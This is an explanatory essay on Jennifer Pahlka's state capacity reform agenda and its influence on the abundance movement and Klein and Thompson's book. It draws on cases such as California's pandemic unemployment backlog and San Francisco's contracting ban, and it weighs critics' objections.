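# Jennifer Pahlka and the abundance movement's state capacity agenda

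## Who is Jennifer Pahlka, and what do "abundance" and "state capacity" mean?

Jennifer Pahlka (born 1969) is an American writer and reformer of public services. In 2009 she founded Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into government work. She was US deputy chief technology officer under Barack Obama in 2013 and 2014 and helped found the US Digital Service. In 2023 she published *Recoding America*, a book about why American government so often fails to carry out its own policies. She is now a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Her work focuses on state capacity, which *A state capacity agenda for 2025* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024) defines as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals.

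The abundance movement is a loose coalition that wants more housing, energy, infrastructure and innovation, and a government able to help supply them. It shares its name with *Abundance*, a March 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Klein and Thompson draw on Pahlka's work, and she has become one of the movement's best-known voices on how government operates once a law has passed.

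### From Code for America to the White House

Pahlka, who is neither a programmer nor a designer, earned a degree in American studies at Yale and worked for a while in a child welfare agency. From the mid-1990s she ran conferences, first for video game developers and then for "Web 2.0" companies, whose light, easy websites included the early Facebook and Flickr. When she began asking officials in Washington how they built and bought software, the contrast with those companies horrified her, she told Kabaservice (2023) in *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka*. The idea for Code for America came from a conversation with a friend, chief of staff to the mayor of Tucson, who asked why her developers could not make apps for his city. He had been through Teach for America, which places recent graduates in struggling schools, and she borrowed its model and part of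 its name. Code for America offered technologists a year in a city government on a small stipend. Pahlka expected nobody to apply, but about 525 people applied for 20 places.

One of the first teams went to Boston, which had just changed its school assignment policy so that more children could walk to school. The city explained the change to parents in a 14-page brochure in seven-point type. Parents needed to know whether a given school was within the walking zone for their address, which a map could show. The team built a website that took the address, the child's age and any siblings already at a public school, and returned a list of schools. The team had a trial version in a couple of weeks and launched the site in a couple of months. In McKinsey's *Delivering services to the public—digitally—with Jennifer Pahlka*, Pahlka recalled city staff estimating that the usual purchasing process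 would have taken at least two years and cost at least $2 million. That is her memory of an official's guess, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between weeks and years persuaded her that the approach was promising.

The Boston site is a fair example of civic tech, the movement of technologists and designers who work to improve public services. In *The New Progressives*, the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan (2024) describes civic tech as the use of technology, data and human-centred design to improve how policy reaches people, often with a social justice aim. He treats it as a distinct field of administrative practice, with consequences well beyond computing.

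Civic technologists work largely on removing administrative burden, meaning the time, paperwork and confusion people face in dealing with government. Moynihan and his co-author Pamela Herd divide it into learning costs (finding out what exists and whether you qualify), compliance costs (the forms and documents) and psychological costs (the stress and stigma). The framework grew out of their own dealings with immigration paperwork and with disability benefits for their child, according to Geyiktepe's write-up of a Harvard panel with Moynihan and Pahlka. California's online application for food assistance, for example, had 212 questions, took 45 minutes and required a computer, because its makers had started from the list of policies they had to comply with. *She co-founded the office that became DOGE. Now, she sees 'irresponsible transformation.'* (Kwon, 2025) reports that Code for America's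 version worked on a phone and took under ten minutes. Pahlka says "paperwork favors the powerful" because people with money and time get through these burdens while others give up.

In 2013 Pahlka took leave to join the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where she wanted to set up an American counterpart to Britain's Government Digital Service. That autumn the government opened healthcare.gov, the website for buying insurance under Obama's health reform. It served eight people on its first day, according to her interviewer in Statecraft's *How to actually implement a policy*. Pahlka helped rescue the site. The US Digital Service, a White House unit that paired experienced technologists with federal agencies, followed in 2014. The second Trump administration later turned it into the home of DOGE, its programme of cuts and restructuring.

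She also served on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, from 2016 to 2020, under both Obama and Trump. In 2020 she co-founded United States Digital Response, which lends volunteer technologists to governments.

### Why she went upstream

By her own account, Pahlka was slow to see how little a better website could do. In 2015 a former Code for America colleague went to work on San Francisco's affordable housing lottery, which had a dreadful application process that was well worth streamlining. But nearly 10,000 people were applying for something like five or ten homes, and a simpler form didn't change their odds. "You can't redistribute what doesn't exist," Pahlka told Moynihan a decade later when discussing the lottery in *A conversation with Jen Pahlka*.

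A second case came from California, where the law legalising marijuana entitled hundreds of thousands of people to clear old convictions from their records. A year after it passed, 23 people had applied. Applicants had to collect forms from one office, fill in others, file them elsewhere, go to court, collect more forms, and return those to the first office. Pahlka's team, working with the San Francisco district attorney, concluded that the process was unnecessary. The convictions were fields in a database, which the government could find and change without applications or volunteer lawyers to help people file them.

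During the pandemic, unemployment claims in California rose tenfold and overwhelmed the state's system. Governor Gavin Newsom asked Pahlka to co-lead a team to find out what had gone wrong. The team found that the part of the system written in COBOL, the decades-old programming language at its core, was paying people quickly, although most people blamed it for the delays. The delayed claims were those that could not be processed automatically and needed an expert. Experts were scarce, and one claims processor who kept apologising for being the new guy had been there for 17 years. California had meanwhile hired about 5,000 extra staff, who could not handle the difficult claims and took up the time of the few who could. Pahlka reckoned that each new hire slowed the work down.

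The job was so hard to learn because of the policy underneath it, which dates back to the Social Security Act of 1935. Legislators and agencies have added to that policy ever since and removed little. New Jersey counts 7,119 pages of active regulations for unemployment insurance alone. Pahlka concluded from the episode that the layers of old policy mattered more than the layers of old technology.

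When Pahlka talks about going "upstream", she means shifting attention from the screens people use to deal with the government to the statutes, regulations, hiring rules and budgets that determine what those screens must include. Code for America's *Delivery-Driven Policy* had already discussed an "implementation gap", and in a blog post from before the pandemic, Pahlka compared policymaking to a car whose steering wheel is only loosely connected to the wheels. In her comparison, the parties fight over who drives, but the winner does not end up where they intended.

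She now describes the problem as a hierarchy of needs, after the psychologist Abraham Maslow's argument that people cannot pursue fulfilment until they have food and shelter. The top level is the promises a governor makes to voters, such as better schools. The next levels down are, in order, the policies for each field, digital infrastructure, and the ability to try something on a small scale and adjust it. The bottom level is whether the government can hire the right people and dismiss the wrong ones, and how much of employees' time goes on paperwork unrelated to results. She told Moynihan that most governors discover about two years into a term that they have neglected the bottom level.

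### What "state capacity" and "proceduralism" mean

Pahlka believes the words "state capacity" appear nowhere in *Recoding America*, though she readily says the book advocates it. Academics used the term long before newspapers did. In *Rethinking State Capacity*, Vaheesan and Callaci, two critics at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, point out that scholars used it to mean a state's ability to pursue its goals independently of powerful social groups. Pahlka and Greenway leave independence out of their definition and use the term only for the government's ability to do what it set out to do. The marijuana records are a very clear example of low capacity, because the law was in force and the officials were willing, yet almost nobody got the relief.

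Under this definition, state capacity is separate from the size of government. Because of California's 5,000 hires, Pahlka is wary of anyone who hears the phrase and concludes that agencies need more staff or money. She told Statecraft that there are only three ways to build capacity: have more of the right people, focus them on the right things, and burden them less. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the goals are good, which helps explain why people with very different politics can use it.

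Proceduralism means judging government action more by whether officials followed the steps than by what they achieved. In federal hiring, for example, filling a post can take nine months, and the agency may still not have tested whether the new employee can do the work. Yet a manager who skips a step to hire a good person quickly might have to answer for it, while one who follows every step does not. Pahlka wants leaders to say openly that hiring the right person in time matters more than having a process no one can fault. She does not want to abolish procedure, but she usually asks what the public gains and loses from it.

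### Where the abundance movement came from

Klein earlier called the idea "supply-side progressivism", and Pahlka regards abundance as essentially a rebranding of it. The older name is more descriptive. Progressives had spent decades helping people pay for housing, health care and education but had thought less about whether there was enough of them to buy, and a subsidy mostly raises the price when supply cannot grow.

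Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a Niskanen fellow, says that none of the abundance movement's components was new, only "shoving them all together into one thing". He discussed the movement's history with his colleague Brink Lindsey (2025) in *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles*. Both men helped build the movement, and they give Niskanen a large part in it, but the components they list are easy enough to verify. Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) divided politics into people who welcome change and people who want to stop it. Matthew Yglesias's *The Rent Is Too Damn High* (2012) treated local housing rules as a national economic problem.

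The campaign for more housing, whose members call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), mattered most to Teles because it had formed even though the economist Mancur Olson's theory implied that it could not. Olson had argued that people organise when each has a lot at stake, as a homeowner does when a tower goes up next door, but not when a benefit is spread thinly over many people, as cheaper rent is. Another strand came from climate politics. After a bill to put a price on carbon failed under Obama, many advocates stopped trying to make fossil fuels more expensive and tried to make clean energy cheaper instead. Solar and wind prices then fell so far during the 2010s that the obstacle was now getting permission to build, and environmental groups sometimes backed the lawsuits against wind farms.

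Teles thinks of abundance as a second axis of politics that cuts across left and right. He places on it socialists who admire the French state planning of the 1950s, technologists on the right, and Klein and Thompson. They disagree about a great deal, but he argues that they all want to "deregulate the state" by removing constraints that government has placed on itself. Lindsey is less sure about the right, where he sees only a tiny group interested in making government work and a great many people who simply want less of it.

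### What Klein and Thompson argue

Klein's shortest summary, in Metacast's *Abundance and the Left*, is that the book is about what people need more of and what stops them from getting it. The book argues, roughly, that American liberals wrote rules in the 1970s and 1980s to restrain business and to protect neighbourhoods and the environment, often for good reasons. Those rules have since piled up and now block homes, clean energy and public transport, and they hobble the government as much as private builders. On this account, the damage is worst in places that Democrats run. The book concludes that liberals should judge themselves by what gets built, and change the rules that stand in the way. The law professor David Schleicher (2025), in *What left-wing critics don't get about abundance*, finds much the same thesis in several other recent books and traces it to a long academic literature,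 especially on housing.

The Week's *The 'abundance' agenda* cites two of Klein and Thompson's examples. In 2021 Congress provided $42 billion for rural broadband, and three years later the programme had not connected one household. In 2023, after a bridge on a critical highway collapsed, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania declared an emergency, waived months of normally required planning, consultation and review, and reopened the road in 12 days with union labour. Shapiro's process would usually be illegal, and Klein and Thompson ask what this implies about the normal one. It is a good question, but a single emergency repair cannot show which of the skipped steps a government could safely skip every time.

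### Who works on the state capacity part

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, is one of three people often mentioned alongside Pahlka. He supplied the legal argument in "The Procedure Fetish", a paper that Lindsey commissioned. The title is his name for the belief that more procedure makes government more legitimate and accountable. Bagley built on earlier legal scholars' warnings that the procedural state of the 1970s would end up unable to act, and his paper gave the movement a way to criticise procedure from the left, on the grounds that it defeats liberal aims.

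Marc Dunkelman's political history, *Why Nothing Works* (2025), follows progressives as they shift from concentrating power in public officials to distrusting that power and adding ways to check it. In DFD's *5 questions for Jennifer Pahlka* (2025), Pahlka recommends the book as a way through "vetocracy", a system in which so many parties can block action that little happens. Dunkelman warns that a government too constrained to serve the public will feed further waves of conservative populism.

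Teles contributes the map and a theory of how such ideas win. He expects abundance to become an organised faction inside the Democratic Party, and possibly one day the Republican Party too.

Pahlka adds the view from inside an agency. Bagley and Dunkelman write largely about opponents who use courts and hearings to stop the government from acting, but most of her stories have no opponent. Nobody sued to keep 212 questions on the food assistance form, and no neighbourhood group defended the paperwork for clearing a marijuana conviction. If she is right, a government could win every fight over permits and lawsuits and still fail to deliver. Modern Power's *Abundance & State Capacity Are Twin Flames* makes a similar complaint, that the movement had worked out the results and policies it wanted but had largely left out implementation.

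Pahlka advises the Abundance Network, a group of officials and civic leaders, but she has never loved the word "abundance". To her, it suggests that people should be rich and own things, whereas she wants more for those who have least. While she was touring with her book *Recoding America*, people kept telling her that her ideas had no constituency. This led her to start the Recoding America Fund, which raises money for groups that work on government reform.

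## What does "Abundance" take from Pahlka's account of why government gets stuck?

Klein was recommending Pahlka's work almost two years before *Abundance* came out. In June 2023 he introduced a podcast interview with her, *The Book I Wish Every Policymaker Would Read*, by calling *Recoding America* one of the best policy books he had ever read. Moynihan says her work features heavily in *Abundance*. It appears mainly in "Govern", the third of the book's five chapters.

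Reviewers differ on what she contributed to that chapter. Karpf, in *"Abundance" is a book for an alternate timeline*, links her to the claim that government loads so many priorities onto each project that costs rise and completion slows. Rohan Sandhu, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, credits her and Dunkelman with showing how legalese and rigid accountability overburden the people doing the work. Readers of the chapter bring up her example of California's unemployment backlog, which Gasarch, in *Notes on Abundance*, finds on pages 120 and 121.

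### The California backlog

American unemployment rose from 4.4% to 14.7% between March and April 2020. By the summer, 4.4 million Californians were drawing unemployment benefits, and the state's Employment Development Department estimated that more than 200,000 others were waiting for someone to contact them about a supposed flaw in their application. Only about one phone call in a thousand got through, so people called their state legislators. The legislators demanded action, and Governor Newsom ordered the hiring of 5,000 people, a move Pahlka later blamed for slowing the work. By the time her team understood the problem, the backlog was 1.2 million claims. These figures come from *Recoding America*, as cited in *Born Under Punchcards*, a review by a longtime friend of Pahlka's. According to KQED's *Doing Democracy*, officials at the time could not say for sure how big the backlog was.

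The hiring backfired because of how the department's systems had grown. Its main database ran on an IBM mainframe from the 1980s. Whenever a law or rule changed, employees wrote keyboard shortcuts to avoid writing more COBOL, and by 2020 a claims processor had several rows of coloured buttons for dozens of these shortcuts. A later modernisation project added two new ways into the same database, so one claimant could have a record in both. The 800-page training manual didn't teach the job, since much of the knowledge was workarounds that colleagues passed on by word of mouth. Each experienced processor therefore got hundreds of requests for help from trainees while their own claims waited.

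The fraud checks also held up honest claims while missing criminal ones. The department required a claimant's name, date of birth and Social Security number to match other government databases exactly. Criminal rings filed in bulk with stolen records that matched perfectly. The system delayed honest people who mistyped a digit on a phone or gave a middle initial where the record had a full middle name. CalMatters (2023) reports delayed payments to some 5 million workers, perhaps 1 million wrongful denials and as much as $32 billion lost to fraud, but cautions that these totals mix state and industry estimates. Erica Chan, a Los Angeles resident, told WBUR (2024) that some of the people she began helping in 2020 waited years for approval.

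Pahlka blames old policy. The California legislature, federal labour regulators and the bodies overseeing the department had all added rules, which often contradicted one another. Adding new technology on top of those rules gets you, in her words, "the same mess you had before, only now in the cloud".

In Pahlka's account, antiquated technology was not the heart of the problem, but readers of *Abundance* seem to have come away with a somewhat different story. Gasarch lists the case under requirements that agencies keep adding and never remove, but the passage he quotes is about COBOL and green-screen monitors. Roosevelt Forward's *"Abundance" Thinkers Asked Many of the Right Questions in 2021* (2025) describes the chapter as a broadside against outdated programming languages. Fleming's *Book Review* (2025), written for the free-market Pacific Research Institute, puts outdated and mismatched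 technology first among the causes, followed by delays in hiring a contractor and pressure from the legislature. The difference matters because someone who remembers only the mainframe will want to buy a new one, which is the remedy Pahlka warns against.

### How procedure produces more procedure

*The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway, 2024), the full text of Pahlka and Greenway's state capacity agenda, gives the clearest account of the theory behind the California story. Klein and Thompson can hardly have used it, because *Abundance* (Klein and Thompson, 2025) had reached page proofs by 3 December 2024 and the Niskanen Center published the paper on 20 December. The paper compares the government to a car with four faults: the brake is stuck, the steering is loose, the driver is heading for too many places at once, and someone outside the car is navigating. Pahlka and Greenway call the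 third fault trade-off denial, and Klein calls it "everything-bagel liberalism."

The stuck brake gets the most explanation, starting with Bagley's "procedure fetish," which Pahlka and Greenway turn into a loop and rename the "bureaucratic anxiety cycle." The cycle can occur without anyone being lazy or malicious. Critics who doubt that an agency is acting legitimately demand more procedure, and officials go along because it lets them show that they followed the rules. The added steps take up staff and time, results get worse, and the critics have new grounds for doubt.

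The main example in "Abundance" is the Pentagon's framework for buying equipment, the 5000 series, which began at seven pages and now exceeds 2,000. The department admits that its purchasing takes so long that ships, planes and software are often obsolete when they arrive. But the page count cannot show that the added rules caused the delay. The Pentagon also buys far more complicated things than it did when the framework was seven pages long.

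Legislators have an anxiety cycle of their own. When an agency's performance frustrates them, they write more detailed instructions. The agency then has less room to use its judgement and feels less responsible for the result, so it performs worse, and the next bill is even more detailed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025), Pahlka said she thinks members of Congress will secretly admit that the laws they pass don't work. California's legislators did something similar in 2020 when they answered constituents' calls by demanding visible action, though the result was a hiring spree rather than a more detailed statute.

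Some procedure builds up even when nobody is anxious. Whenever a large organisation designs a process, people suggest extra checks, each a sensible response to some possible risk. Pahlka and Greenway call the cumulative effect the "tyranny of tiny decisions". It is very hard to undo, because removing any one check means arguing against something reasonable. Pahlka and Greenway think the only protection is a leader with the authority to decide what to leave out.

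Lawsuits add another feedback loop. When someone sues an agency, or a congressional committee summons its officials, the agency usually defends itself by showing that it followed procedure. Opponents learn to look for steps the agency skipped or did badly. The agency then writes longer and more careful procedures, which give the next opponent more to search. Pahlka told Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts Conversations with Tyler, that people in the bureaucracy are "just always waiting to be sued".

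Cowen doubted that better accountability would fix this. He argued that outcomes are hard to measure and slow to appear, so demands for accountability for outcomes tend to become accountability for process, and he sees the same thing in big, profitable companies. Pahlka largely agreed but thought government was worse, because a company that fails to get results will probably fail financially too. Her answer is fair, but it narrows her claim. If large companies also have too much process, some of what she describes comes with being large, and the anxiety cycles explain only the additional process in government.

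### How a flexible law becomes a rigid rule

The loose steering has a different cause, which Pahlka and Greenway call the cascade of rigidity. A law or executive order states a general principle that leaves room for judgement. The department turns it into guidance, the agency below turns the guidance into policy, and the bureau below that turns the policy into a checklist. Each level reads the text from above a little more narrowly than intended, so the staff at the bottom end up following a rule that no legislator voted for.

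Federal hiring is their best-documented case. The governing principles of hiring on merit and keeping out bias and nepotism are sound. But to guard against favouritism, agencies gave the early screening to human resources staff and excluded the future colleagues who understand the job. In 90 percent of hiring actions, the only screening is now a résumé review and a questionnaire in which applicants rate themselves. The résumé review often means looking for the exact words of the job description. Only 51 percent of postings lead to a job offer. In the rest, according to Pahlka and Greenway, managers throw away months of work because the people on the list plainly can't do the job.

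The 90 percent figure directly supports the claim that agencies rarely test for skill. The 51 percent figure is weaker evidence, since a posting can also end without an offer because the budget changed or the preferred candidate went elsewhere. If postings where experts assess the applicants end in an offer far more often than other postings do, the screening is probably why so many end without one.

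Pahlka and Greenway's most detailed example comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress passed the Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act, or MACRA, to pay doctors more for better care. Doctors already found Medicare's reporting rules burdensome, and many were threatening to stop taking Medicare patients if the new rules were as bad. Small practices, which rural patients depend on, were least able to cope.

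Congress had anticipated this and exempted doctors who treated very few Medicare patients. The staff implementing the law at first interpreted it as requiring doctors to prove they were exempt with a full year of data. An exempt doctor would have had to update the practice's systems and report for twelve months before learning that none of it had been necessary. The interpretation was technically accurate, but it would have driven the doctors the exemption was meant to keep out of Medicare.

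Another clause let small practices form "virtual groups" to get some of the advantages of large ones. Staff concluded that Congress had ordered them to build a platform where doctors could connect with each other, a "Facebook for Doctors". A staff member on loan from the US Digital Service doubted it. She expected that a query through the agency's own legislative affairs office would never reach Congress, so she broke protocol and contacted the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which helps members draft bills. The office confirmed that Congress only wanted to let small practices report together.

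The MACRA case is persuasive about how the cascade works, because both the misreading and its correction are on record. It is less persuasive about the harm, because the team fixed both problems in time and the mass departure of doctors is only a prediction. The case also suggests that part of the barrier was custom. A staff member cleared up the question about the virtual groups in one conversation with the right office. She had to break protocol to have that conversation, but Pahlka and Greenway mention no law that stood in her way.

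Pahlka and Greenway would like that kind of conversation to be routine. Most government programmes follow what software developers call a waterfall process, where each stage finishes before the next begins and later stages don't feed back into earlier ones. They argue that this suits building a submarine, because engineers know the water pressure at a given depth in advance, but suits a benefit programme badly, because nobody knows beforehand how doctors or claimants will react. British ministers can correct a law's details through "secondary legislation", which Parliament accepts or rejects without amending, and about 3,500 such measures pass each year. The United States has no equivalent. But Pahlka and Greenway concede that Britain has many of the same profound problems, so a quick way to amend the rules is not enough by itself.

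### What the book adopts and what it leaves out

Klein and Thompson define state capacity in almost the same words as Pahlka and Greenway, judging by the passage Commonweal quotes. They also share Pahlka's view that the long quarrel over the size of government has hidden a decline in what government can do. Accounts of the "Govern" chapter suggest that they borrow both her argument about policy accretion and the California case.

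*Abundance* also agrees with Pahlka about contractors. Fleming reports, with disapproval, that it wants government to outsource less and employ more full-time staff. Pahlka and Greenway make the same case under their fourth fault, the outside navigator, and cite the strongest number in their diagnosis. Zachary Liscow of Yale found that one more state transport department employee per thousand residents is associated with a 26 percent lower cost per mile of highway. This is a correlation, and well-run states may be better at both staffing and building. The finding is also hard to reconcile with California's 5,000 hires unless, as Pahlka believes, the kind of employee matters more than the number.

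The argument that liberals care more about process than results comes mainly from Bagley, not Pahlka. Klein credits Bagley with it in Talk Easy's *Ezra Klein's Call for 'Abundance' in America*. Bagley argues that lawyers judge a government by whether it followed its procedures, while voters judge it by whether their lives improve. Klein's own example is the rural broadband programme, which put states through 13 or 14 steps. Each step was meant to prevent corruption or ensure fairness, but voters still had no broadband.

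Pahlka's history also differs from the book's. Klein traces the trouble to the New Left of the 1970s and to Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who boasted during his 2000 presidential campaign that nobody had sued the government more than he had. According to *Born Under Punchcards*, Pahlka dates the habit of court-like review to 1946, when opponents of the New Deal in Congress wanted to restrain the agencies Roosevelt had created. She and Greenway add that both parties have loaded agencies with mandates ever since. Klein and Thompson do blame the right for fighting government, but they wrote their book mainly to change liberals' minds, and a history centered on liberal lawyers serves that purpose better than one that blames both parties.

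The parts of Pahlka's account that blame no one in particular seem to have had the least influence on *Abundance*. Gasarch and Karpf both go through the book chapter by chapter, and neither mentions federal hiring, the cascade of rigidity or the way Congress's own frustration feeds back into its laws. The book also leaves out most of her remedies, since Klein and Thompson say in their conclusion that they are not offering a set of policy solutions. Pahlka would expect an agency to keep hiring from applicants' self-assessments and reading statutes literally even after the lawsuits stopped and someone set priorities, whereas a reader who knows only *Abundance* could reasonably expect those two changes to be enough to make it work.

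### How much a few cases can prove

Nearly all of this evidence consists of failures, and Pahlka encountered many of them because someone had called her in to help. Her experience is therefore useful for understanding how things break, but it is a poor guide to how often they do. Roosevelt Forward similarly complains that *Abundance* singles out problems and skips successes.

Pahlka and Greenway list bright spots: online passport renewal, better digital services for veterans, free tax filing for people on low incomes, and weather forecasts that predicted almost every detail of Hurricane Helene's track. They attribute these successes to unusual political cover, often in an emergency. That may be true, but it is hard to disprove, because any success can count as an exception. The successful teams also worked under much the same hiring and purchasing rules as everyone else, so the rules can't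 fully explain why government gets stuck.

The facts of the California backlog are compatible with three different explanations. Pahlka blames accumulated rules. Fleming reads the case as proof that government is the problem and the private sector is the answer. *Born Under Punchcards* says Pahlka avoids the question of power. It argues that unemployed people have no lobby and that policymakers have sometimes made benefits hard to get on purpose.

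Cases like this are much better at ruling out explanations than at showing how much of the government's general slowness comes from procedure. California showed that extra staff can make a backlog worse, and MACRA showed that officials acting in good faith can nearly defeat the law they are carrying out. The pandemic offers a better test, because every state faced the same surge in 2020 under the same federal framework, but each had its own layers of rules and software. If Pahlka is right, the states with the simplest rules should have paid people fastest, regardless of how old their computers were.

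## How does Pahlka want progressives to change government process, and what do critics say?

Pahlka begins her case to progressives with something most of them already believe, that paperwork favours people with money and time. She then applies the same reasoning to laws that require community input before anyone builds housing, a kind of process progressives tend to like. These laws also impose a burden, and she told Moynihan that the people who use them are mostly those who already have resources and want to protect the status quo.

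Improving the application form for San Francisco's housing lottery couldn't add any homes, which convinced Pahlka that progressives who care about the people worst hurt by paperwork need to increase supply as well as redistribute. She also argues that people are leaving Democratic states for Republican districts, which will make it harder for Democrats to win elections.

The lottery proves that there was a shortage but not what caused it. On housing, though, Vaheesan and Callaci, who reject most of the abundance argument, agree with Pahlka that zoning rules in wealthy suburbs are excessive. They disagree with her when she extends the argument from housing to government in general.

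### Deregulating government and deregulating firms

Pahlka knows that this sounds like deregulation, a word that makes progressives uneasy, so she distinguishes removing the steps that government imposes on itself from loosening the rules on private companies. She thinks the country needs both but would start with the first, which she calls "the easy stuff". She is more careful about the second. She argues that good service designers can often make a rule cheaper for a housing developer to comply with while keeping its protection. In some cases she would drop the rule. Letting nurses do some of what only doctors may do now would bring more care to low-income communities, but people in licensed professions like the barriers that keep others out.

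The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, disputes that the abundance movement is selective about which rules it would cut. Its *Fact Sheet Abundance Agenda* (2025) calls abundance a deregulatory agenda that targets rules private developers dislike, including safeguards for workers and the environment.

Pahlka's distinction works well for federal hiring or a food assistance form, where no company stands to gain from a looser rule. It fits permits poorly, so "the easy stuff" is a smaller category than the phrase suggests. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. But those actions include letting a company use federal land and lending money to a private builder, so shortening the agency's procedure also reduces the burden on the company.

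Pahlka also has reservations about the movement. She told Moynihan that abundance is no "magic pill" and that the technocratic version she cares about would blur into a political agenda because Klein and Thompson command more public attention.

### Four priorities and three questions

Pahlka and Greenway's capacity agenda sets four priorities: hire the right people and fire the wrong ones, reduce procedural bloat, invest in digital infrastructure, and close the feedback loop between policy and implementation. The first two form the bottom level of Pahlka's hierarchy of needs for governors. She advises governors to set goals for that level on their first day and give the work to their best people, and says they needn't mention it to voters, because "no one wants to hear this". A governor who wants quicker results can copy another state's benefit system or simplify permits for an existing priority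 such as housing.

Pahlka and Greenway are as concerned with firing as with hiring. They cite a federal survey in which three-quarters of supervisors with an unacceptable performer had tried ten or more ways to deal with the problem. Even the most effective methods worked less than half the time. Pahlka and Greenway would keep the merit principles in civil service law but let the managers responsible for results choose their own teams, with human resources staff as partners rather than gatekeepers.

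For procedural bloat they propose that leaders in Congress and the agencies ask three questions about any procedure:

1. What harms should it protect against?
2. Does it protect against them well, as officials practise it today?
3. Is that protection worth what the procedure costs?

Rules become more rigid as they pass down through an agency, so the text of a law may look sensible even when officials' current practice does not. Pahlka and Greenway therefore tell reformers to look at the forms and templates that staff use.

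They also want officials to defend a decision first as reasonable, and only then by the steps that led to it. They say a process should, where possible, move from a default of no to a default of yes, with some way to catch and fix bad results. That suits mistakes a government can undo, such as a wrong benefit payment, but not those it can't easily undo, such as the loss of a wetland. "Where possible" also leaves open who decides which mistakes can be undone. They warn against exemptions too, because each fast track for a favoured project adds a rule everybody must learn.

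Pahlka and Greenway's clearest target is the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which requires federal agencies to get approval before they collect information from the public. Approval takes nine months on average. In December 2024 they asked Congress to reform the act. By April 2025 Pahlka was calling for an end to the act in a two-part essay in her newsletter, *Eating Policy*, titled "Why the Paperwork Reduction Act needs to go" (Pahlka 2025). In the subtitle of the second part, she wrote that no other country had tried to reduce burden in this way and that the approach hadn't worked.

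Opponents can often challenge a decision in court over a procedural fault, without showing that the decision did any harm. They may object, for example, that an environmental study left out something that earlier studies included, even if it was irrelevant this time. Courts may not take such complaints seriously, but agencies fear them, which is partly why environmental impact statements now average more than four years and 600 pages. Pahlka and Greenway would limit civil servants' suits to substantive wrongdoing. They would also revise the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, which courts have read as inviting close scrutiny of almost everything an agency does.

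Pahlka also wants lawmakers to remove a mandate or constraint for every one they add. Ohio's lieutenant governor's office used AI to find 2 million words that the state could cut from its code, and the Army retired 52 old requirements documents for equipment. The Social Security Administration still pays a one-off death benefit of $255, although the median funeral now costs almost $8,000. Pahlka and Greenway doubt that the benefit justifies the cost of administering it.

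Counting is a crude control, since a legislature could offset a heavy new mandate by deleting a form that nobody uses. Politics is a bigger obstacle, because politicians, particularly on the left, usually campaign on what they will do rather than on which policies they will remove. Pahlka's ChinaTalk interview, *Jen Pahlka*, adds that nearly every dysfunctional policy has a constituency that benefits from it. She has continued to argue for removal anyway. In two newsletter essays in August 2025, she urged politicians to weed out old policy and to clear clutter in the manner of Marie Kondo, the Japanese tidying consultant.

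### San Francisco's boycott of 30 states

Klein's phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" refers to programmes such as the federal subsidies for semiconductor factories, whose applicants had to set out their plans on climate, gender and economic equity. Pahlka and Greenway's term, "trade-off denial", applies to both parties. Their best example is a contracting rule in San Francisco, which can be checked against the city's records.

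In October 2016 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors barred official travel to states that had weakened legal protections for LGBT people, and barred contracts with companies based there. It later added states that restricted abortion or voting. By 2022 the list had reached 30 states, according to the city's Budget and Legislative Analyst's *Impact of the Chapter 12X Contracting Ban* (2022).

The ban targeted discrimination in other states, but a review by the City Administrator found that no state had cited it as a reason for changing its law. Scott Wiener, who wrote the ban, said he had expected other cities and states to join but that the coalition never formed.

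The third question is about cost, where the evidence is weaker than people suggest when they quote it. The analyst put the administrative expense at $474,283 over about five years. The larger figure, $23 million to $47 million in higher prices, is an illustration based on 13 contracts from 2016, before the ban. The analyst assumed that weaker competition would have added 10 to 20 percent to their cost. The research behind that assumption put the savings from open competition at 20 percent at most, but the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2023) cited extra costs of "upwards of 20% annually" in its press release announcing the repeal.

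The waivers are better evidence. Between July 2021 and July 2022, 35 departments approved 538 of them, for contracts worth over $791 million. Department heads granted waivers to their own departments, most often saying that the ban would harm city services or finances. In an earlier sample of 47 waivers, 26 lacked the written justification that the rules required. So San Francisco did weigh its boycott against cost and service, but it did so hundreds of times a year, with a form each time, and left the choice to the officials with the least reason to enforce the ban. Pahlka and Greenway want someone to have the authority to make that choice once, a job that software companies call product management.

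The supervisors voted 7 to 4 for repeal in April 2023, about six years after the ban took effect (Pahlka and Greenway say seven). But this was an easy case because the boycott had no visible benefit to justify its cost. The three questions help much less with a procedure that protects someone but is expensive, and most of Pahlka's critics are defending procedures of that kind.

### Who takes part

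In answer to the claim about paperwork and power, Vaheesan and Callaci agree that big business is better represented than working people when an agency invites comments on a proposed rule. But they point out that wealthy people also vote more, and nobody proposes to abandon elections. Their example is the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to ban noncompete clauses, which stop employees from leaving for a rival firm. The proposal drew 26,000 comments, more than 25,000 of them in favour, and thousands described what a noncompete had done to the writer's career. The commission learned how the contracts worked in practice and improved the rule.

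They defend the everything bagel on similar grounds. They argue that a programme is more likely to get through Congress and survive afterwards if it gives unions and advocacy groups a stake, and that doing so will often mean more process. San Francisco's boycott also fails by this standard, because it recruited no allies.

Pahlka also wants to hear from the public, but she and Greenway would do it by watching people try to use a form or website and then fixing whatever stops them. This reaches people who would never write to a federal agency. It works when everyone agrees on what the service is for, but it can't settle whether a neighbourhood wants a highway. The noncompete comments also suggest a refinement that fits her own theory. Sending a comment takes far less effort than fighting a housing project through months of hearings, so perhaps the powerful dominate where taking part is hard.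 If so, the remedy is to make participation easier, not necessarily to reduce it.

### Hostile courts and abusive presidents

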